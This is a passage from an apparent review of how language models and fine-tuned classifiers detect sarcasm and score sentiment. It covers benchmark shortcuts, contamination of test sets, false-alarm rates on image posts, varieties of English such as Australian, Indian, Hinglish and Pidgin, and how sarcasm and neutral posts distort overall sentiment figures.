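where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1 for a positive score, −1 for a negative one and 0 for anything within 0.05 of zero. "Oh great, another meeting" might get 0.8 for $M$ and −0.5 for $E$, so the signs differ. "I queued for nine hundred years" would be negative on both counts and fail the test, although many datasets count exaggeration as sarcasm. The full system is less strict. It also estimates whether the writer intended sarcasm, and a simple statistical model, trained on labelled texts, weighs the scores.

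The researchers run their agents in parallel because they think people process meaning, situation and intention more or less at once. But the agent that estimates the normal feeling needs the imagined situation first, so the process is still partly sequential.

### A reasoning model on television clips

None of the models named so far is newer than the first half of 2025. Newer reasoning models write out a chain of thought by default, so comparing results with and without one is less informative for them. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tests one such model, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, on MUStARD++, a dataset of television clips. The model's zero-shot macro-F1 was 63.1, compared with 70.1 for a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, trained on the task. The models used more than text, so these scores are not comparable with the text-only ones, but they suggest that reasoning alone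 had not closed the gap for an open model of that size. Training for sarcasm helped more, raising a smaller Qwen model's score from 54.6 to 72.1.

### Hashtags, text length and other shortcuts

A classifier can do well on a sarcasm dataset without learning anything about sarcasm. If the sarcastic posts in a collection happen to be shorter than the sincere ones, a classifier that learns to label short posts as sarcastic will also do well on the test posts, because they come from the same collection. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports this kind of length shortcut in sarcasm and fake-news datasets, and notes that the usual split into 80% training and 20% test data can't reveal it. The paper recommends also testing the classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on and measuring how much of its accuracy depends on length.

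Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models were almost perfect at detecting sarcasm written by a language model, but no better than chance on human speech. After examining and intervening in the models' internal states, they concluded that the models had picked up on the predictable style of machine-written text. The chance-level result can't hold for every model on every human text, since GPT-4 Turbo got 80% of the Ghosh tweets right with no examples. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust high scores on synthetic benchmarks.

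Shortcuts also complicate the comparison between fine-tuned and zero-shot models. A classifier fine-tuned on Ghosh can learn from more than 32,000 training tweets what people who use #sarcasm tend to write about. Part of any lead it has over a zero-shot model may therefore come from patterns specific to the dataset, and that part would disappear on tweets from elsewhere.

Hashtags can reveal the correct label more directly. Dataset builders who find texts by searching for #sarcasm or #not normally delete the tag afterwards, but one of the seven texts that SarcasmBench prints as examples is "I just love having grungy ass hair #not." GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all labelled it correctly, which required little understanding of sarcasm because the tag was still there. It is unclear how many such tags remain in the six datasets.

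Other examples in the same list make the models look worse than they probably are. All three models called "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" sarcastic. The gold label is "not sarcastic", and Zhang, Zou and colleagues say the models rely too heavily on the pattern "I just love", but most readers would surely agree with the models. GPT-4 also missed a sentence about being half Spanish and unable to speak Spanish, which has the gold label "sarcastic" although nothing in its wording signals sarcasm. When writers label their own sentences, as in iSarcasmEval, the labels can be correct but impossible to infer from the text.

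Models that score well on these datasets may also do worse on other varieties of English. *The Register Gap* (2026), on Nigerian public discourse, describes how a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. A model could do well on American tweets and television scripts without having to detect such a switch.

### Old test sets in the training data

IAC-V1 and Riloff date from 2013, SemEval from 2018 and MUStARD from 2019. As with the treebank, language models may have been trained on the test texts, perhaps with their labels. MUStARD also comes from television, so a model trained on scripts and fans' discussions of *The Big Bang Theory* may already have information about a scene and how the audience took it.

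If GPT-4o saw the test labels in training, comparisons with fine-tuned classifiers would be unfair, since researchers keep those labels out of a classifier's fine-tuning data. Memorisation is less likely to explain the differences between prompts, because the model's training data is the same whichever prompt it gets. But a long prompt could still help a model reproduce memorised text, and the six questions begin by asking it to summarise the conversation and repeat the line. Running the same prompts on tweets and dialogue written after the model's training ended would separate the effect of memorisation from that of the prompt.

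## Missing context: the author's intention, the conversation and the tone of voice

Some sarcasm depends on information that isn't in the text. A tweet may refer to something that happened to its writer that morning, and a line of dialogue may be sarcastic only because of how an actor said it. People who see just the words can miss the sarcasm too, so a model's error on such a text is weak evidence about the model's ability. Some researchers have measured how much sarcasm people miss, and others have supplied the missing information in a story, a recording or a photograph.

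### Asking the people who wrote the tweets

For *iSarcasm*, Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. They wanted to capture whether the writer meant to be sarcastic (intended sarcasm) rather than whether readers thought the tweet was sarcastic (perceived sarcasm).

Earlier datasets mostly relied on hashtags or readers to label sarcasm. A search for #sarcasm misses sarcastic writers who don't use the tag and picks up people complaining about sarcasm. Readers have to guess the writer's intention. The two methods can also give the same tweet different labels. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 tweets from the Riloff dataset that had originally carried a sarcasm tag. Annotators who saw them without the tag had labelled 486 (58%) as not sarcastic.

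Each person in the survey submitted one sarcastic tweet, with an explanation, and three sincere ones. After a linguist's check, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets remained. None of them contained #sarcasm or a similar tag.

The explanations show how much context a reader may lack. One person thanked a novelist for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and added "You did not disappoint!" According to the explanation, the novelist had berated this person in front of a large audience. Another tweet reads "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while", which sounds like mild congratulation. It was about a gambler who had cashed out for 5,000 on a bet that would have paid 295,000. Other tweets need no explanation, such as one that calls staring into the fridge without ever choosing anything "a cool way to diet".

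### How often readers and classifiers agreed with the authors

Three crowd workers read each tweet in the test set, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority answer.

| Author's label | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere according to the people who wrote them. Their F1 score for the sarcastic class was 0.616. They also didn't agree well with each other, since Cohen's kappa, which is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

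These figures may slightly understate how well people recognize sarcasm. The readers all came from one country, while 56% of the survey's contributors were British and 41% American, so many tweets were judged by someone from a different country than the writer. Contributors also had to explain only their sarcastic tweets, so nobody would have noticed if someone in a hurry submitted a mildly ironic tweet as one of the three sincere ones. A reader who caught the irony would then have been marked wrong.

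The classifiers did much worse than the readers. The best was MIARN, a neural network that looks for words that clash with each other. It scored only 0.364 on this dataset, compared with 0.874 on an older dataset of tweets with sarcasm hashtags. Oprea and Magdy conclude that the older datasets may be biased or contain mostly obvious sarcasm.

Part of that fall occurs because sarcasm is rarer. This lowers F1 for the sarcastic class, since the same rate of false alarms produces more of them for every sarcastic tweet found. MIARN found 79% of the sarcastic tweets and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 60% of the sincere ones. With equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere tweets, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.66. This is still a poor result, since a program that calls everything sarcastic would get 0.67 on such a set, but the drop from 0.874 to 0.364 exaggerates how much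 harder the authors' labels are to predict.

### GPT-4 compared with those readers

Language models have done better on author-labelled texts, though their scores still look low. Zhang and colleagues' best result with GPT-4 Turbo on iSarcasmEval, the successor to iSarcasm, was an F1 of 52.3, with two examples in the prompt. The readers scored 61.6 on iSarcasm, which seems comfortably higher.

However, only 13% of the texts in that iSarcasmEval test set are sarcastic, instead of 19%. Suppose that readers there also found 70% of the sarcastic texts and wrongly flagged 13% of the sincere ones. Their F1 would be about 54, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's with two examples. The texts are different, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that readers would also have lacked most of what GPT-4 Turbo was missing after the examples had shown it where to draw the line between sarcastic and sincere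 texts.

Missing context can't fully explain GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms. Without examples, it flagged 38% of the sincere texts as sarcastic, almost three times the readers' rate. A reader who doesn't know what happened at a book signing normally still assumes that a thank-you is sincere.

### Irony in short stories

Psychologists test how people understand irony with short stories that state the relevant facts before anyone speaks. *What's behind a P600?*, a study of brain responses to irony, describes one about two opera singers. In one version their performance is terrible, and in the other it is impressive. In both, one singer then says, "Tonight, we gave a superb performance." The remark is ironic after the first version and sincere after the second, so readers can't tell which it is from the words alone.

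Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used twelve stories of this kind in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each story had an ironic and a sincere version, and nobody saw both versions in one session. People and models had to say whether the speaker believed what they had said. Fifty people took the test, and each model took it fifteen times, in a new chat each time.

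The version of GPT-4 available in April 2023 did significantly better than the people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did significantly worse. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right but missed some of the ironic ones, and LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both kinds.

GPT-4's advantage was probably small. Strachan and colleagues report differences from the human scores of 0.00 for GPT-4, −0.17 for GPT-3.5 and −0.42 for LLaMA2-70B. They call these Z values, but a Z of zero can't be statistically significant. The numbers look more like typical differences in the share of stories answered correctly, since 0.17 is two stories out of twelve and 0.42 is five. If so, a typical person did about as well as GPT-4, and the significant difference comes from the people who got a story or two wrong.

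The format also makes irony easier to detect than it is on Twitter, because the story supplies the facts and the question points to a possible gap between what the speaker said and what they believed. GPT-3.5 made more of its mistakes early in a session, which suggests that even the previous stories helped. If the novelist's outburst were placed before the book-signing tweet, the two would form a story like these, and GPT-4 would very likely have interpreted the tweet correctly.

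*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested five newer model set-ups on a related task, a set of "strange stories", some of which depend on sarcasm. Full marks required both the right answer and a good explanation. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and a Claude model with reasoning switched off all got full marks. The same Claude model with reasoning switched on scored 0.83, as did Grok-3-mini. That score fits one lost point out of six, which is too small a difference to show that reasoning did any harm.

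Both models lost marks on the same story. A father asks his child to clean the kitchen. The child decides to do the cupboards as well, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but concluded that he had only looked at the clean part of the room. de Haan and colleagues think this is partly because a model can't picture the kitchen and see that the mess would be almost impossible to miss. That may be right, but they don't say in their summary of the story that he saw the flour. Grok-3-mini's reasoning also mentioned that he might want to encourage the child, which is plausible.

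### Television dialogue

In speech, the voice and face convey much of the information that is missing from text. *Attenuated impression of irony created by the mismatch of verbal and nonverbal cues* (Nuber, Jacob and colleagues, 2018) notes that typical adults can detect irony from a mismatch between a speaker's words and their expression, even with no other context. A transcript loses this mismatch because it records only the words.

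MUStARD++ has 1,202 television clips with sound, picture and transcript, half of them sarcastic. In published results, a model that could see and hear the clips scored lower than one that only read the transcripts. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 67.5 with transcripts alone, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*. Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, which had the sound and picture too, reached 63.1 in *SarcasmReasoner*. The models and prompts differed, and the second score comes from only part of the dataset, so the gap doesn't show that sound and picture are useless. Still, access to the actor's voice and face wasn't enough to make this open model good at the task.

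Li and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the human labels, which gives a cleaner comparison. The F1 was 69.1 with text alone, 67.5 with sound alone and 70.8 with both. Sound was nearly as informative as text, but adding it to text raised the F1 by less than 2 points. One likely reason for the small gain is that the researchers averaged the sound measurements over the whole clip, which blurs cues to sarcasm such as a drawn-out "great".

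### What training on sarcasm changed

The trained support vector machine beat Qwen3-Omni by seven points, but the test portion has only about 180 clips, so the gap is about 13 of them. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues then tried to close it by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in steps:

| Model | Macro-F1 on MUStARD++ |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, no written reasoning by default | 60.8 |
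| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking | 63.1 |
| Support vector machine, trained | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 54.6 |
| … after training on the larger model's analyses | 69.1 |
| … after rewards for correct labels | 70.2 |
| … with a further reward for well-supported evidence | 72.1 |

In the first step, the larger model wrote eight analyses of each training clip, covering the words, the voice and the picture. The researchers kept only the complete analyses that ended in the right label and trained the smaller model to imitate them. This step produced 14 of the 17 points gained. The larger model could therefore often produce a good analysis of a clip, even though its single answers on the test clips were unreliable.

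The later steps used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours the ones with higher rewards. At first the rewards were for correct labels in the required format. The last version added a reward for evidence that matched the clip, because models sometimes cite cues, such as an eye roll, that are not in it. The three trained versions did not differ statistically significantly on MUStARD++, but on a larger set of Chinese stand-up comedy, reward training significantly improved accuracy.

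The last reward had a clearer effect on the explanations. Annotators preferred descriptions of the picture from the model trained with it 55% of the time and those from the model trained without it 14% of the time, with ties making up the rest. But the model trained with it also mislabeled sincere lines as sarcastic more often, so a better description of the picture evidently doesn't settle whether a line is sarcastic.

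People can find that hard to settle too. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3 label the transcripts of 11,024 podcast clips, and the models disagreed on 2,884. Two doctoral students in phonetics then judged the disputed clips with access to the recordings. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.58), although these were the hardest clips. In one of them, a host remarks that the speakers are usually separated "by oceans and stars" but are now in the same room. The clip was labelled "sarcastic", partly for its playful tone, though many listeners would call the remark a flourish.

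### False alarms on image posts

On social media, sarcasm often depends on a picture posted with the text. *Focus on What You Need* (Wu, 2026) includes a post about "enjoying this cooler weather" that reads as sincere until the reader sees the image, which shows a temperature of 103°F.

Wu compares many systems on MMSD, a collection of Twitter posts with images. One is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and is now long out of date. Without examples it found 96.5% of the sarcastic posts, but its precision was only 59.4%. The test set has 959 sarcastic posts and 1,450 others, so those percentages work out roughly as follows:

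| Label in the dataset | GPT-4V: sarcastic | GPT-4V: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 926 | 33 | 959 |
| Not sarcastic | 632 | 818 | 1,450 |
| Total | 1,558 | 851 | 2,409 |

GPT-4V missed almost nothing, but it got there by calling nearly two-thirds of all posts sarcastic, including 44% of the sincere ones. (The counts imply an accuracy of 72.4%, and the published figure is 71.0%, so they are slightly off.)

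In ordinary use the precision would be much worse, because most posts aren't sarcastic. If 50 of 1,000 posts were sarcastic, GPT-4V would, at the same rates, find 48 of them and wrongly flag about 414 others, so only about one flag in ten would be right. A company that reversed the sentiment of every flagged post would misclassify far more posts than one that ignored sarcasm.

MMSD takes its labels from hashtags, so some of the 632 false alarms may be sarcastic posts without a tag. A cleaned version, MMSD 2.0, makes a rough check possible. Other researchers made it by removing giveaways such as hashtags and relabelling doubtful posts, which raised the number of sarcastic posts in the test set from 959 to 1,037. *IRONIC* (2025) gives results on MMSD 2.0 for GPT-4o and for InternVL3-14B, an open model. Its precision and F1 scores are averages over both classes, but together with the class sizes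 they are enough to calculate each model's errors. The last row is Wu's own system, trained on the dataset.

| Model on MMSD 2.0 | Sarcastic posts found | Other posts wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 96% | 47% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 95% | 41% | 75% |
| InternVL3-14B, direct answer | 58% | 14% | 74% |
| InternVL3-14B, chain-of-thought | 88% | 36% | 74% |
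| Wu's trained system | 90% | 15% | 86% |

GPT-4o flagged sincere posts about as often on the cleaned labels as GPT-4V had on the old ones, so bad labels are probably not the main cause of these false alarms. Missing context is probably not the main cause either, because the trained system was given the same posts and made far fewer false alarms. Some of its advantage may come from patterns specific to this dataset, but the posts still contained much of the information it needed.

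InternVL3 had the opposite problem when it answered directly, missing 42% of the sarcastic posts. With chain-of-thought prompting, it caught far more of them but also flagged far more sincere posts as sarcastic, so its accuracy barely changed. A model prompted to look for a clash between text and picture will often find one, because cheerful captions under unremarkable photographs are common.

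## Sentiment scores on posts known to be sarcastic

A company that tracks opinion about its products needs the right sentiment for each post, so sarcasm matters only if it makes the scores wrong. Measuring this effect requires texts labelled for both sarcasm and sentiment, which are rare. *Emo-Jev* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on both sarcasm and sentiment, but it uses different texts for each, so its results can't show how sarcasm affects sentiment scores.

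*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) also lacked sentiment labels for its sarcastic tweets, so it measured a classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweet sentiment had an average confidence of 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. The paper interprets the lower figure as a sign that the classifier registers some uncertainty, but the difference is only 0.029, so low confidence would be a poor way to find sarcastic tweets.

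### Tweets about nuclear power

In 2025, researchers studying tweets about nuclear power built a set of 5,929 tweets with human labels to test how well language models fine-tuned for sentiment analysis handled sarcasm. Some of the models had been trained on tweets about nuclear power and others on tweets about many subjects.

| Training data | Sentiment accuracy on sarcastic tweets |
|---|---|
| Tweets about nuclear power | 30% |
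| General tweets | 60% |
| With slightly altered copies of tweets added | about 85% |

An accuracy of 30% is worse than random guessing, which would get 33% with three classes and 50% with two. If sarcasm only made the model's answers random, its accuracy should be close to those levels. The lower accuracy suggests that the model often classified posts by their literal meaning and so picked the wrong polarity.

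The researchers blame the narrow training data, arguing that tweets about a single topic are too alike to teach a model how sarcasm works. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of topic, because two collections of tweets can also differ in size, balance of positive and negative tweets, and label reliability. Any of these could affect accuracy on sarcastic tweets.

As a check, the researchers counted the sarcastic tweets in each collection using helinivan's *English Sarcasm Detector*, a BERT model trained on news headlines. Tweets are written very differently from headlines, so the counts may be badly wrong.

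The result with altered copies also fits the explanation poorly. Changing a few words in a tweet adds no new topics and little new style, yet accuracy was highest of the three with the altered copies. Perhaps the models mainly needed more training on tweets like those in the test. A cleaner experiment would use two training sets of the same size and topic, one with plenty of sarcasm and one with none. Until someone runs it, the narrow-data explanation is a reasonable guess about one topic, although Song and colleagues repeat it as a general lesson.

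### Rewriting a tweet without the sarcasm

The same researchers also removed the sarcasm from the tweets before scoring them, which raised sentiment accuracy by up to 21%. Even if that means 21 percentage points and the weakest model gained all of them, its accuracy would be only 51%, lower than that of the model trained on general tweets.

Translating sarcasm into sincere English is an older idea than today's language models. *Sarcasm SIGN* (2017) built a system to do this using 3,000 sarcastic tweets, each with five plain versions written by people. Its method focuses on sentiment words, since "wonderful" in a sarcastic "what a wonderful day" has to become something negative.

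This invented tweet shows what a sentiment score can miss: "Great, the new reactor is only ten years late. Money well spent!" The scores below are also invented and use the 0 to 10 scale.

| Version | Plausible score |
|---|---|
| Original, taken literally | 8 |
| "It's disappointing that the new reactor is ten years late." | 3 |
| "The new reactor is ten years late and a disgraceful waste of money." | 1 |
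| "Nuclear power is a waste of money." | 2 |

All three rewrites get the polarity right, but the first two differ by two points in intensity, and the tweet doesn't show which is closer to what the writer meant. Whoever rewrites it has to choose a strength, and the sentiment model's score then reflects that choice. The last version also changes the target. The writer may well support nuclear power and be angry with the builders, and that difference matters a lot to anyone measuring support for nuclear power.

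Producing any of these rewrites requires knowing that the tweet is sarcastic and what its writer thinks. A language model that can produce them could simply report the sentiment, so the gain in accuracy partly measures how good the rewriter is. On ordinary posts, where nobody has marked the sarcasm, a rewriter may also mistake sincere praise for sarcasm and rewrite it as criticism. GPT-4 Turbo's many false alarms on iSarcasmEval suggest that this would happen often with a model of that age.

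The wording of the instruction matters too. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* uses a prompt that instructs the model to preserve the exact polarity of the reviews it paraphrases. For a sarcastic tweet, "polarity" could mean that of the words or that of the opinion, and the instruction doesn't specify how strong the sentiment should be.

*Reading with Intent* (2025) tried neutral rewriting on a different task, answering questions using passages from a search. Removing the sarcasm from accurate passages made them easier for the model to use. Rewriting made almost no difference when the sarcastic passages also contained false information, as expected, since the false claims remained.

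### Australian, Indian and British English

*BESSTIE*, by Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025), contains texts labelled for both sentiment and sarcasm. The texts cover three national varieties of English and come from Google reviews of local places and Reddit comments in forums such as "melbourne", "India" and "UnitedKingdom". The researchers left out reviews of tourist attractions because visitors might have written them. About 12,600 texts remained after labelling.

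They also kept only reviews with two or four stars, because those with one or five were too easy to classify. A small classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 when separating one-star from five-star reviews, but only 0.79 with two and four stars. Strong sentiment therefore makes polarity easier to classify, even though the strong classes were so difficult in five-class tests.

One native speaker per variety labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, and discarded texts with no clear sentiment. Two of these three annotators were authors of the paper. The kappas in the table come from a second person relabelling 50 texts from each variety. The macro-F1 scores are averages over nine models, each fine-tuned and tested on the same variety. Six were small BERT-type models, and the other three were Gemma 2, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5, which have 22 to 72 billion parameters.

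| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic share, Google reviews | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sarcastic share, Reddit | 42% | 13% | 22% |
| Agreement on sentiment (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Agreement on sarcasm (kappa) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1, sentiment, Reddit | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1, sarcasm, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

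Srirag and colleagues don't score sentiment separately for the sarcastic comments, although their labels would allow it. The Australian figures give a rough lower limit on accuracy for these comments. The macro-F1 of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, so even if every error had fallen on a sarcastic comment, the models would still have judged the sentiment of about half of those comments correctly.

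That is well above the 30% of the nuclear-power models, even though the models here also trained on narrow data, from three Australian forums. Their higher score may come from the roughly 740 sarcastic comments with sentiment labels in that data. If so, a lack of sarcasm in the training data hurts performance more than a lack of variety.

A bias towards "negative" on Reddit comments could also explain this result. The annotators' instructions defined sarcasm as irony or mockery that expresses contempt or ridicule, so nearly all of it must be negative. Most of the other Reddit comments were negative too (68% of all the Australian comments, 88% of the British). A model with this bias would get most sarcastic comments right without detecting any sarcasm.

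### Why the Indian scores were lower

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tests, and Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards varieties spoken mostly by people whose first language is English. The gap is large for sentiment in reviews, and the amount of training data doesn't explain it, since there were 1,648 Indian training reviews and only 946 Australian ones.

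The case is weaker for sarcasm. The Indian and British training comments each included about 220 sarcastic ones, and the scores were almost the same, 0.56 and 0.58. Australian English had more than three times as many and scored 0.62. The number of sarcastic examples could explain most of that pattern.

The researchers also examined a sample of errors by Mistral, the best model overall. In 90 errors on Indian English texts, they found 97 dialect features, such as a missing "the" or "a". They did not count the same features in texts that Mistral got right, where missing articles may be just as common. Only 14 of the 213 errors they examined across all three varieties of English seemed to need more context.

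One odd score also distorts the paper's comparison of small and large models. The small models averaged 0.74 over all tasks and the three large ones 0.67, a difference Srirag and colleagues attribute to the small models' architecture. But Qwen, one of the large models, scored only 0.45 on the Google reviews, close to the 0.43 that a program would get by always answering "positive". It scored 0.82 on the Reddit comments, so its training on the reviews probably went wrong. If Qwen had matched BERT's 0.88 on the reviews, the large models' average would have been 0.72.

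### Moving from one variety to another

Srirag and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral on one variety and tested it on the other two. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable. Fine-tuning raised its sarcasm scores considerably on the same variety but lowered them on the others. They take this as evidence that sarcasm depends on local language and culture.

The variety of English may matter, but two other things changed along with it. Sarcasm was three times as common in the Australian comments as in the Indian ones, so a model trained on the Australian comments would probably label too many Indian comments as sarcastic. Each variety also had its own annotator. Since kappas were around 0.5 even between two people from the same country, some of what Mistral learned must have been one person's idea of sarcasm. To separate these causes, several people from each country would have to label the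 comments, and the training sets would need the same proportion of sarcastic comments.

*Nek Minit* (2025), a follow-up on the Australian and Indian texts, tests whether models can explain the sarcasm when prompted with a version of Lee and colleagues' questions. It uses only sarcastic texts, so it can't measure how often models mistake non-sarcastic texts for sarcasm.

### Headlines in a mixture of Hindi and English

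Many people in India mix Hindi and English in a single sentence, a mix often called Hinglish. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) compared four open language models with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on detecting sarcasm in Hinglish. They measured only sarcasm detection, using 2,344 headlines, half of them sarcastic.

| Model | Accuracy on Hinglish headlines |
|---|---|
| Phi 4, zero-shot | 60.4% |
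| Llama 3.1, with examples in the prompt | 62.3% |
| DistilBERT, trained on English headlines | 56.9% |
| … then on more English headlines | 64.5% |
| … or on Hinglish tweets labelled for sentiment | 58.9% |
| … or on Hinglish headlines | 83.9% |

The table shows the best of the four language models for each kind of prompt. DistilBERT led them by more than 20 points despite its small size, but it had trained on about 21,000 headlines and the language models on none. Majumder and Sen plan to compare it with fine-tuned language models next, which would be fairer.

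The headlines are also an odd test of sarcasm. The sarcastic ones come from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, and the rest from *HuffPost*. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them into Hinglish, and two annotators judged 15% of a sample of the translations unsatisfactory. Even the best DistilBERT model missed the sarcastic headline "Child's favorite restaurant also dad's favorite bar". It is a joke, but it doesn't say the opposite of what the writer means. DistilBERT could do well by learning how *Onion* headlines differ from lists such as "15 things to bring on your summer adventures", and the language models' prompt didn't mention satire. helinivan's detector was trained on the same collection of headlines, which is another reason to doubt its counts of sarcastic tweets.

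The sentiment row shows more directly how the two tasks are related. Training on sentiment labels in the right language raised accuracy on sarcasm by only two points. The sentiment set had only 1,935 tweets, but training on a similar number of sarcasm-labelled headlines raised accuracy by 27 points.

### A switch into Nigerian Pidgin

Celestine Achi writes in *The Register Gap* that in Nigeria, switching into Pidgin can mark sarcasm but can also signal solidarity or rising emotion. Achi's example is "You don try well well", a Pidgin remark that praises someone's effort. It is sincere at a graduation but sarcastic when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

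Achi wrote 30 test items of this kind, each with a description of the situation, and was the only person to label them. The labels record the sentiment of the words separately from what the speaker means. Achi designed the scheme for a commercial media-monitoring product, so an independent test would be welcome.

With only the lists of possible labels in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly in 28 of 29 items but identified the variety of language (Standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin or a mixture) in only 10 of 30. This doesn't fit Achi's argument that mistakes about the variety lead to mistakes elsewhere. The descriptions probably made the irony obvious, as the short stories about opera singers did. Adding definitions and examples raised the number of correct variety labels to 22, while correct irony judgements fell to 27.

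These scores don't test the claim that a switch into Pidgin marks sarcasm, which remains an observation by someone who knows Nigerian media. A test would present the same remark with and without the switch, leave out other details that give away the sarcasm, and ask both Nigerian readers and models whether the speaker was sarcastic.

Gemini identified the speaker's intention in 26 of the 30 items but the sentiment of the words alone in only 20. Perhaps the situation influenced its answers even when the instructions were to ignore it. The usual complaint is the opposite, that models take sarcasm literally, but 30 items are too few to support a firm conclusion.

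### The effect on an overall figure

Most users of sentiment analysis want a total, such as the share of posts that are positive. Sarcasm can distort that total only as far as sarcastic posts are common. Suppose that every sarcastic post is negative, that the tool chooses only between positive and negative, and that its errors on sincere posts cancel out. If $q$ is the share of posts that are sarcastic and $a$ is the tool's accuracy on them, the tool overstates the positive share by

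$$q \times (1 - a)$$

The next table combines the shares of sarcasm in *BESSTIE* with the three accuracies from the nuclear-power study. The results are in percentage points.

| Source of posts | Sarcastic share | Accuracy 30% | Accuracy 60% | Accuracy 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Google reviews | 1% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Australian Google reviews | 7% | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Indian Reddit comments | 13% | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
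| British Reddit comments | 22% | 15.4 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Australian Reddit comments | 42% | 29.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |

For the Indian reviews, even the worst tool is less than a point off, so a better sarcasm detector would not be worth paying for. Movie reviews may be similar, since sarcasm accounted for only about 7% of the GPT-4o reversals that Messerschmidt and colleagues read. On an Australian forum, however, the worst tool would be useless. The real distortion will often be smaller than the table implies, because some irony is friendly. When the tool scores a mock insult as negative, that error offsets a sarcastic compliment that it scores as positive.

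A constant error would matter less to a company that only tracks changes over time, but the error may change with the share of sarcastic posts. Suppose half of the posts about a company are positive and 7% are sarcastic. After a scandal, the positive share drops to 35% and the sarcastic share rises to 22%, as annoyed customers start making jokes. A tool with 30% accuracy on sarcasm would report a fall in the positive share from 54.9% to 50.4%, a drop of 4.5 points instead of the true 15. With 60% accuracy, the reported drop would be 9 points.

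## Neutral posts read as positive or negative

The calculation for sarcastic posts assumed that every post is either positive or negative. Many posts are neutral, and a model that misreads them also distorts the overall figure. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found that language models often read neutral posts as positive or negative, and they attribute this to the feelings that models associate with particular words.

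### How often models missed neutral posts

Chen and colleagues began with 3,000 tweets from SemEval-2017, 1,000 from each class. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 came close to RoBERTa on positive and negative tweets but was far behind on neutral ones. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) found a similar gap in Turkish shopping reviews. A fine-tuned BERT model recognised 61% of the neutral reviews, while Qwen3 32B recognised only 31%. Without the neutral reviews, the two models had almost the same accuracy, 90.4% and 90.8%.

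The main experiment used 7,323 neutral tweets from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 neutral Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset with labels for 27 emotions and "neutral". The table gives the percentage of these posts that each model called positive or negative.

| Model | Tweets: positive | Tweets: negative | Reddit: positive | Reddit: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 43.2 |
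| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 10.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 60.4 |

Even GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five language models, misread 62% of the neutral tweets. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Chen and colleagues write that all five leaned towards "positive", but GPT-4 Turbo leaned slightly towards "negative" and DeepSeek was almost even. The Llama results are also inconsistent. A model that recognises 24% of neutral posts can't have a neutral F1 above 0.39, so the Llama 3 that scored 0.59 was probably a different version or set-up.

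### What Monday has to do with it

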